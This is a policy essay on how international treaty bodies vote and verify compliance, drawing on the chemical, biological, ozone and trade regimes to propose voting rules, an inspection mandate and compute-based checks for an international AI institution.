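Under consensus, a text has an even chance of passing only if each of the 128 states is about 99.5 per cent likely to accept it. Five veto holders are much less of an obstacle, but a text that each of them would probably support still fails four times in ten. A few opponents hardly affect the outcome under the two-thirds rule, which still blocks a text with only 60 per cent support.

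Governments do not decide independently. Negotiators change a text until the objectors can accept it, so consensus succeeds more often than the table suggests, but often by weakening the text, as happened in Geneva. States also vote in blocs. If the 128 followed ten bloc leaders who were each 99 per cent likely to accept, consensus would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Few governments like to object alone. Pressure from the others can persuade a small state that depends on their trade or aid, though it has much less effect on Russia or the United States.

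But a state that can block a text can also demand a concession on something unrelated, or punish a rival for it. The nuclear review conferences failed in 2015 over the Middle East and in 2022 over Ukraine, disputes that had little to do with most of the text. The arithmetic is therefore better for comparing voting rules than for predicting any particular vote.

The choice of voting rule also depends on which countries will obey the result. Suppose that two countries hold 90 per cent of a dangerous technology. A rule that requires their consent might produce an agreement 30 per cent of the time. That agreement would cover all of the technology, so average coverage would be 30 per cent. A majority rule might produce an agreement 95 per cent of the time, but if both countries stayed out, average coverage would be less than 10 per cent. Now suppose that 128 countries hold equal shares and 20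 of them stay out. The majority rule would cover about 80 per cent on average, far more than a consensus rule could. Frontier AI is closer to the example with two countries and engineered biology is closer to the one with 128, although a pathogen from any of the 20 countries that stayed out could still reach everyone.

### Voting by two thirds

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Its members must first seek consensus, and the chair delays any vote by 24 hours while they do. In late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In June 2018 Britain asked the organisation's members to let its own staff name those responsible, and they agreed by 82 votes to 24. Russia called the decision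 unlawful but remained a member, and the staff later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks.

The International Whaling Commission had a worse experience with an even higher threshold. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling, which met the required three-quarters majority. A member that objected in time was not bound, and Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and came back ten years later with a reservation to the ban. Japan left in 2019. Whaling still fell a lot, so the ban was worth having, but the countries that most wanted to hunt whales ended up not bound by it.

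The difference probably comes from what the losers had to give up. The chemical weapons vote produced information that embarrassed Russia's ally but required nothing new of Russia itself. The whaling vote took an industry away from countries that had joined the commission to manage it. An AI institution that published findings about a member's models would be in a similar position to the chemical weapons organisation. If it ordered a pause in training by majority vote, it should expect the whaling commission's problem on a larger scale.

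### Majorities in two groups at once

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals protects minorities differently. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through a decision called an adjustment. They must try for consensus first. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Six months after the formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, with no need for ratification and no right to opt out.

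The original 1987 rule instead required two thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the rich countries that used most of them. Negotiators agreed on the two groups in London in 1990, when they also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards.

Parties have adjusted the limits several times since 1990. In 2007 they moved up the phase-out of one class of substitute chemicals, by ten years in developing countries. They reached every adjustment by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule may still have mattered, because an objector that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to settle. But the fund and the cheap substitutes also made agreement easier, and the record does not show how much the rule contributed, if at all.

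States accepted this partly because the power is narrow. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A government joining the protocol could therefore roughly predict what others might impose on it. An AI treaty could copy this by letting members vote to lower an existing capability threshold but requiring ratification for any new kind of duty.

### Adoption unless everyone objects

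The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes by what lawyers call reverse consensus, which means that members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them agree to reject it. Since the country that won would have to agree too, adoption is practically automatic. The trade rules before 1995 required ordinary consensus. A ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it.

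The weak point was the appeals court. Either side can appeal against a panel's ruling, three judges hear each case, and members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and then every appointment from 2017. It complained that the judges missed their deadlines and invented obligations governments had never agreed to, and some other members partly agreed. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government could now block it by appealing.

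The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeals process among themselves in 2020, without the United States. The rule on adopting rulings was still in place, but one member had made it ineffective by using a different rule, elsewhere in the system, that still let a single objection block a decision.

### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar reversal to get around the Security Council veto. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto any new ones. Resolution 2231 solved this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a veto would restore them.

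Any country taking part in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, so diplomats called the mechanism the snapback. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. If no other member proposed a draft resolution, the Council's president had to, so members could not avoid the vote.

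The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council replied that the United States no longer took part in the deal and had no right to use it, and the Council did nothing. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback in August 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that South Korea put forward the required draft because it held the presidency. On 19 September the Council rejected continued relief by 9 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour and received four, so it would have failed without a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that a draft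 backed by China and Russia to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later.

On paper, the mechanism had worked as its drafters intended. But Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, arguing that they ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the European move an abuse of process. The dispute soon affected enforcement, because sanctions need a committee to run them and experts to report violations, and the Council must agree on both. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft, backed by 11 members, to extend the mandate of the expert panel on Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel.

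The committee on Iran could not work either, because Council members had not agreed on a chair. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) noted that disagreement over chairs had left all the sanctions committees minimally active. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, which is the better reading of the resolution. But two permanent members ignore them and nobody monitors them, so they are much weaker than the sanctions the deal suspended. As at the WTO, the states that lost under the reversed rule could still obstruct the appointments.

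Designers also need to consider what happens if members agree on nothing. On 30 October 2026 the Council considered two drafts on its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The American draft would have ended the mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one, while the Russian draft would have extended it for a year. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that Russia vetoed the American draft and that its own draft won only three votes. The mission's mandate therefore expired the next day, an outcome neither draft had proposed. An AI inspectorate that needed regular renewal could end the same way.

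### Proposals to restrain the Security Council veto

Since abolishing the veto would take a Charter amendment, reformers have mostly asked the five permanent members to use it less. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Security Council Report counts 107 states in support, but no permanent member other than France. The same year, a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct for all Council members, elected or permanent. Its supporters promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain asked for the word "credible" as a condition of its support. The code has 130 state supporters, including France and Britain but not the United States, Russia or China.

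France and Britain gave up very little, because neither has cast a veto since December 1989. Russia, the United States and China all have. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists, up to 7 April 2026, 156 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 22 by China and 18 by France.

Vetoes have also become more common. Permanent members blocked 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, according to Security Council Report, compared with 30 in the previous 25 years, so the yearly rate roughly tripled. They blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and fewer in 2025, when the United States and Russia cast two vetoes each.

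The General Assembly chose to publicize vetoes rather than seek promises about their use. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, it decided by consensus to meet within ten working days of any veto and debate the matter, unless an emergency session was already dealing with it. The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself, though so far each has chosen to speak. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the decision, and Security Council Report suggests they saw it partly as a way to draw attention to Russia.

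United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists 20 occasions when a permanent member cast a veto after the new rule began. Russia vetoed on 12 of them, four together with China, and the United States on the other eight. The rule led to 14 debates, none of which produced a resolution. Emergency sessions dealt with the other six vetoes and sometimes produced resolutions. At least two more vetoes followed in the autumn. The Assembly scheduled a debate for 10 November after the one on Western Sahara, but as The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* points out, it has no power to overturn a veto.

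In *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*, Russia's deputy ambassador argued against the reform by citing 17 vetoes in its first two and a half years, almost three times as many as in a comparable earlier period. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are a more likely cause of the increase than the debates, and Russia cast many of those vetoes. But she is right that the prospect of a debate did not deter permanent members when they cared about the result.

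Pakistan has proposed abolishing or severely restricting the veto or, failing that, adding elected members to the Council as a counterweight (Geo News, *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power*, 2026). More elected seats could change which drafts get enough votes. All five permanent members would still have to accept a draft, so the 59 per cent in the table would stay the same.

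All these counts leave out the draft resolutions that nobody submits because a veto seems certain. According to the United Nations, Myanmar's delegate complained to the Assembly in 2026 that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on his country. Governments could extend the promise of veto restraint to cover existential technology risks, but the two states that matter most for frontier AI have not made that promise even for genocide.

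### What studies of voting rules have found

The examples so far are individual cases, chosen to be instructive. Thomas Sommerer and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 30 international organisations between 1980 and 2011. They measured the yearly growth in the number of decisions made by each organisation's main body of member states. They compared this growth with three features of the organisation's design: majority voting, delegation of state powers to independent bodies, and access for outside groups such as campaigners and companies.

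Organisations with more majority voting increased their output faster, after controlling for the other features. Access for outside groups was associated with higher output mainly where majority voting was also stronger, and delegation helped more where outside groups had better access. On this evidence, changing only the voting threshold will probably achieve less than also giving the institution an independent staff and giving outside groups access.

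However, counting decisions ignores their importance, so a body that passes fifty minor resolutions appears to outperform one that agrees on a single inspection treaty. States may also adopt majority voting where they already trust one another, and that trust would then explain some of the extra output. The finding is good evidence that majority voting and productivity go together, but weaker evidence that imposing majority voting on rivals would make them productive.

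Formal rules can differ from practice too. *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Gould, 2016) recorded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt and widespread shift towards consensus, which Gould argues made decision-making more opaque. One reason may be that a consensus leaves no record of who gave way or what they received for it. A recorded vote at least shows citizens what their government did, which should matter to people who share the American worry about accountability.

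Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, explain states' willingness to give up a national veto by the number of members and the breadth of the organisation's work. More members mean more possible blockers, so the veto is a greater obstacle for everyone. But a broad remit makes it harder for a government to foresee where others might outvote it, so it has more reason to keep its veto. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies among the members is related to the design of general-purpose organisations, but not of those with a specific task. An AI institution that has to include both the United States and China therefore has a better chance of majority voting if its remit is narrow.

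### A draft rule for the AI institution

The Call for Control gives no voting rule for the institution it proposes. The following draft assumes that the institution has its own treaty and that the United States and China have joined. It divides the members into host states, where companies train frontier AI, and all other members.

| Decision | Rule | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Convening members when a system crosses a capability threshold | Automatic | Nothing can |
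| Technical standards | Consensus for 60 days, then two thirds of those voting, including a majority of each group; a state can opt out within 90 days if it publishes its reasons | More than a third of the votes, or half of either group |
| Routine inspections | No vote, because the treaty already authorises them | Nothing can |
| Challenge inspections | Go ahead unless the institution's board votes to stop them | Three quarters of the board |
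| Sanctions | Two thirds of each group, without the vote of the accused state | More than a third of either group |
| Senior appointments and the budget | Two thirds of those voting; until members agree, officials stay in office and last year's budget continues | More than a third can delay a change, but cannot leave a post or the budget empty |

The rule for standards combines the Montreal Protocol's two groups with an opt-out. Suppose there are eight host states and each is 70 per cent likely to accept a standard. A majority would agree about 81 per cent of the time, but all eight only 6 per cent of the time. Even the United States and China together could lose a majority vote, so the opt-out is meant to keep them from leaving. Opting out should have consequences. Other members could refuse to recognise safety evaluations from a country that had rejected the standard for those evaluations.

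Inspections need the strongest protection against blocking, because a state with something to hide will always find reasons for delay. The board can stop a challenge inspection to guard against frivolous or hostile requests, but only by a three-quarters vote, a threshold taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused state therefore can't block an inspection without the support of many other board members.

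Sanctions should be the hardest measure to adopt because mistakes would do serious harm and the targets would be powerful. The accused host state would not vote, and five of the remaining seven members would have to agree. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, sanctions would pass about 65 per cent of the time. The institution could suspend a member's voting rights or its access to shared testing facilities, but sanctions that bind every UN member would still require a Security Council decision. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes on peaceful settlement, though members have seldom insisted on it.

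If members lift sanctions as part of a settlement, the settlement could include a snapback to restore them. The text would have to say who can trigger it, whether that includes a state that has left the agreement, and who decides if the trigger was valid. Resolution 2231 was unclear enough on these points that states disputed its snapback in 2020 and again in 2025.

The rule on appointments is meant to prevent vacancies like those left by the WTO's missing judges and the Iran committee's missing chair. The selection of a UN Secretary-General carries a similar risk. On 30 November 2026, a month before António Guterres's term was due to end, the leading candidate to succeed him again drew objections from two permanent members, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026). However, keeping officials in post could let a minority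 that likes the current director keep that person there for years. A limit of two extra years, after which the deputy takes over, would reduce this problem.

The most obvious threat to this design is that the United States may never join. The group of host states would then lack its most important member, and a majority within it would reassure nobody. The Call's signatories could still use the rules among themselves, but mainly as practice.

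Members might also disagree over who belongs in which group. If a simple vote decided this, a majority could add friendly countries to the host group until they outnumbered the real hosts. The Montreal Protocol partly avoids this problem by defining its developing-country group partly by measured consumption per person. An AI treaty could use the amount of training compute in each country, which the institution's staff would have to be able to measure. Giving each host votes in proportion to its compute would be a mistake, because the United States probably has more than half of the total and would gain its own veto.

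Funding is harder to protect because the largest contributor can stop paying even if last year's budget formally remains in force, and no voting rule will replace the missing money. A reserve covering a year's inspections would at least give the other members time to make up the shortfall.

The United States and China may demand a veto as a condition of joining, as the great powers did in 1945. The other members should concede a veto over sanctions, which would rarely pass against either country and would hardly work if they did. They should not concede one over inspections, because each of the two could then keep inspectors out of its own laboratories whenever the other had grounds for suspicion.

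## Writing a verification mandate

A voting rule can protect inspections from obstruction, but inspectors first need a text that gives them the right to go somewhere and look at something. The Call for Control asks only for an institution that can "enable verification". Whoever drafts its mandate will have to answer eight questions:

1. What must states declare?
2. Which sites may inspectors visit routinely, and at what notice?
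3. Who can demand a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a place where someone suspects a violation), and who can stop it?
4. May inspectors use intelligence that governments give them?
5. How can the host protect commercial and military secrets?
6. Do the inspectors judge the evidence, or does a board of governments?
7. May inspectors name a culprit, or only report what happened?
8. Who pays?

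Giving inspectors wider access reassures other states but makes the state with the most to hide less likely to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with all of these verification questions, mostly in an annex much longer than its main text, while the Biological Weapons Convention leaves nearly all of them open.

### What chemical inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, bans any toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and keeps only the types and amounts suited to that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, waterworks can legally use chlorine to treat water, but chlorine is a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town.

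Inspectors can't easily check a purpose, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, ranked by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets out members' duty to declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, as well as plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Members must also declare many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. An AI treaty would likewise need a list so that companies know what to declare, and a general ban to cover whatever the list's authors did not foresee.

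The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to sites that its member states declare. They watched the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. In a normal year they also visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. Members share most of the cost on a scale based on UN dues, but a state that declares chemical weapons generally pays for the inspectors who check their destruction.

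During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state may protect secrets through "managed access". It can cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals, and have inspectors pick a random share of the buildings instead of seeing them all. A state that closes off a room must try to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. A state may reject individual inspectors in advance, but not after the OPCW has announced the team.

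### The inspection that nobody has requested

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The accusing state sends the OPCW the location and the reasons for its concern.
2. The 41-member Executive Council, made up of governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. As IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains, that takes three quarters of all its members, which means 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
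3. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the team lands.
4. It can negotiate over the boundary of the site, but must let the team into the requested area within 108 hours of arrival.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on site and then report the facts. The Council decides whether anyone broke the treaty, and whether the accuser abused its right.

The Council cannot block an inspection if eleven of its members abstain. If the treaty had required a majority to approve each inspection, an accused state with many allies could have blocked one by persuading 21 members to abstain.

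No government has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that by July 2025 no member had requested one, or a formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The inspectors who found undeclared weapons in Syria in 2026 had the new government's support, so their visits were not challenge inspections.

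Several things probably deter states from requesting an inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state can answer with one of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knows about the site. The host has up to five days between the notice and full access, so the team may find nothing and seem to clear a guilty state. Traces of nerve agent can survive a clean-up, but an AI company could delete its records in minutes, so an AI mandate would need a much shorter delay or a duty to keep records.

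Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a first request for such an inspection after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. By then governments were used to a less confrontational route, because the OPCW had been sending special missions to Syria with the government's consent since 2014. It has also run missions in Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. These missions are easier to arrange, but a host that agrees to a visit can still set conditions or delay it.

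Perhaps the threat of an inspection has deterred some violations without an inspection taking place. It did not deter Syria, and it becomes less believable the longer the procedure goes unused. Members have also neglected the practical arrangements. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not supplied radio frequencies for inspectors to use. A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

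### Giving inspectors the power to name a culprit

Until June 2018, the OPCW's teams in Syria could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but could not say who. That month Britain won a two-thirds vote that created a team to identify the attackers there. Elsewhere, the OPCW may help identify attackers only if the country where the attack took place asks.

Russia argued that the members were adding a power the treaty did not contain and taking over the Security Council's role. The majority had the better case on the first point, because the International Peace Institute (2017) had noted before the vote that some investigations under the treaty could already determine whether a particular member had used chemical weapons. No member had requested such an investigation, so the decision let the staff do similar work without waiting for a formal accusation.

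The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had supposedly given up its whole arsenal years earlier, so al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that the government had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again.

Members had settled most matters without a vote until the new mandate divided them. In November 2018, Russia and its supporters opposed the budget that funded the new team, and it passed by 99 votes to 27. Contested votes have been common since. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, though probably more because of its invasion of Ukraine than because of this dispute. But no state left the treaty, and routine inspections continued. The loss of consensus was tolerable because, before the mandate, no official body could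 name the attacker even when everyone could see the victims.

The inspectors' doubts about Syria also proved justified. They had refused since 2014 to accept its declaration as complete, but could not prove what was missing while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled their access. After he fell in December 2024, the new authorities helped them. OPCW (2026) describes a visit in January 2026, postponed from 2025 because of poor security, to an undeclared location at a military base. In May another team reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Verification had therefore given inspectors enough evidence to maintain their suspicion for ten years, but they could not find the weapons without the host's cooperation.

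### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention applies the general purpose criterion to germs and toxins, so it already covers pathogens that nobody has made yet. But the treaty itself does not require members to declare anything. They have agreed to exchange annual reports on such things as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but only about half do. The treaty's support unit has had about four staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the convention as heavily under-resourced and short of useful enforcement mechanisms.

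The Soviet Union showed very early that a state could violate the Biological Weapons Convention without being stopped. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. After joining, it expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued.

A member that suspects another can call a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Delegations from 89 countries attended the meeting in Geneva, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia's Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), and American and Ukrainian experts presented a detailed rebuttal. Members did not agree on a finding. In November the Security Council rejected a Russian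 proposal for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. The accusation was baseless, but no international inspectors had a mandate to visit the laboratories and settle the matter. American opponents of verification tend to overlook that an inspectorate would have been useful to the accused in this case.

Governments came close to creating a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft measures for a legally binding instrument. A paper from the BWC Special Conference lists declarations, visits, inspections and investigations among the important elements. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories and plants. A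 new organisation would have made randomly chosen visits to these sites and investigated suspected violations.

Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said that visits to facilities would endanger American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The United States also worried that other members would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment. Mahley did not ask for amendments, because he thought the whole approach, borrowed from other arms treaties, did not suit biology. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped.

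He was right that the draft was weak, but this was partly because American negotiators and industry had pressed for narrow visits. Many European governments thought a weak inspectorate would be better than none and could improve with practice. The Ad Hoc Group still formally exists. When members created a new group in 2022, they specified that it would not replace the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

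### Sixty days of talks and an AI proposal

By 2021 the American government wanted to restart work on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, Jenkins (2021) told the other members that these efforts had made little progress in two decades. The 2022 review conference set up a working group on seven subjects, including verification, to run from 2023 to 2026. The group decides by consensus and has 60 days for substantive talks, the last five of which are 7 to 11 December 2026.

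Half the text of the Working Group's report was still open at the end of 2025. By the close of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of it, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because nothing counts until members accept the whole report, and the chair had set aside several of the hardest subjects, including the role of consensus itself. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls as deeply contested.

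The main result on verification is a plan for next year's review conference to create another working group. Members agreed on this by February 2026 but then argued about what the group may discuss. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that the United States wanted to limit verification to the ban itself and the duty to destroy weapons. Others wanted it to cover every provision, including the right to trade in biology for peaceful purposes, so that they could also challenge countries that refuse exports. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". China officially supports a binding protocol with verification, but it risks little by doing so because others are likely to block one.

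From the second day of the December 2025 session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, dropped any amendment that only one delegation supported, a procedural change worth copying. CBW Events' *'Slow, slow, park, park, slow'* (2025) quotes him as telling delegates, "Consensus here is not a veto." The change left fewer paragraphs open, although a single state can still refuse the final report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could collapse without a deal in December. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates are already wondering about another forum, and suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

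President Trump told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the United States submitted no working paper to the December session but held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. There, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. The detailed accounts of the August 2026 session record no American text on an AI verification system.

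DiNanno's ideas are sensible, and better screening of DNA orders could prevent some misuse without a treaty. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* rightly objects that AI cannot supply a verification regime that members have not agreed to. Software can compare declarations with trade records and publications, but members must be required to make those declarations and inspectors must be allowed on site afterwards. A shared system would also raise the question of whose secret data trained it. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) doubts that states would trust conclusions whose reasoning they could not inspect.

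### Whether anyone can verify biology

The scientific objection is that legal and illegal work look the same. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory studying how a virus spreads may need to make dangerous variants. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material that enters and leaves a plant, but microbes multiply, so a missing gram means little. Staff can also sterilise a room in hours, so an inspection that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a site is complying.

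Supporters of verification reply that they do not need proof, only a chance of detection high enough to deter cheating. If a weapons programme is hidden at a declared site and each yearly visit has a one in ten chance of turning up something suspicious, the programme has only a 35 per cent chance of escaping notice over ten years (0.9¹⁰). This assumes that the visits are independent. If the host hides the work equally well every year, they are not, and the chance of detection is lower. Routine visits cannot detect a programme at an undeclared site.

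False alarms are a bigger problem than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose there are 5,000 laboratories, five of them guilty, and a visit raises suspicion at 20 per cent of the guilty ones and 1 per cent of the innocent. Visiting every laboratory would produce one correct alarm and about 50 false ones. An AI system that scanned published research would have the same problem. An alarm should therefore lead to private questions and a second visit before anyone makes an accusation.

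The supporters' best evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 war. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. It could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced agents for biological weapons. Inspectors had detected the programme through its imports, but this took them four years, even with Security Council powers that no government would accept in peacetime.

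Verification is thus more promising against a large state programme, which needs staff and supplies for years, than against a small team altering one contagious virus, though the small team may be the greater existential risk. A detection rate that deters a cautious government does much less to stop people who don't mind getting caught, or to prevent a terrible mistake in a laboratory doing legal work. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on using AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality. That goes too far, because governments can require each other to outlaw the work and screen DNA orders even where inspectors would rarely find anything. But nobody should present a biological inspectorate as protection against every engineered pathogen.

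| Question | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear (non-nuclear-weapon states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Weapons since 1946, and many civilian plants | None in the treaty; annual reports that about half of members file | All nuclear material, and more under the Additional Protocol |
| Routine visits | Yes | None | Yes |
| Inspection on suspicion | Any member can demand one; 31 of 41 Council members can stop it | Complaint to the Security Council, where a veto applies | The IAEA can request one, but needs the state's cooperation |
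| Who judges | Governments on the Council, or all members | Nobody, unless the Security Council acts | Governments on the IAEA's board |
| Naming a culprit | Staff can for attacks in Syria; elsewhere if the attacked state asks | No standing power | Staff report on a state's compliance; the board makes the formal finding |
| Yearly money | Around €80 million | A few million dollars at most | About €150 million for safeguards from the regular budget |

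### Filling in the clauses for AI

States have never used the chemical treaty's strongest power, the challenge inspection, because requesting one means accusing another state. An AI institution could avoid this problem by requiring its staff to make a fixed number of short-notice visits every year, say 20. Some would be to undeclared sites, and staff would choose part of the list at random. A visit would then not imply an accusation, and staff could include a site that worried them without saying why. The 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention used random visits to declared sites for the same reason. States would still need the right to demand a challenge inspection, since 20 visits could easily miss an urgent case. To make it harder to use visits to gather secrets, the mandate could cap the number made to any one country.

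Inspectors should be free to use or reject governments' intelligence. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector who had made the story up. An AI inspectorate would depend heavily on American agencies for information about Chinese sites, so its reports should rest on evidence that its own staff have confirmed.

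The founders should also decide in advance whether staff may name those responsible for an incident. Adding this power later broke consensus at the OPCW, which could still decide by a two-thirds majority. The wording will need care, because an AI agent may cause harm that nobody intended. Staff could identify the system, its operator and the safeguard that failed, and let governments and courts decide who is legally to blame.

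The states that host frontier developers could pay for routine inspections, as states with chemical weapons pay for their own inspections, and recover the cost from the companies. If the states paid a year ahead, their payments would also fund the institution's reserve.

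## What inspectors could check in AI development

Inspectors who enter a data centre need something they can measure, and most proposals for checking AI agreements begin with the specialised chips that train frontier models. A new training method is hard to track because it can be sent by email, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count and trace back to a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

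### How many chips a training run needs

Researchers measure compute, the computing work used to train or run an AI system, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the advertised speed of an H100, an Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit.

1. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for a single chip.
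2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days.
3. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.

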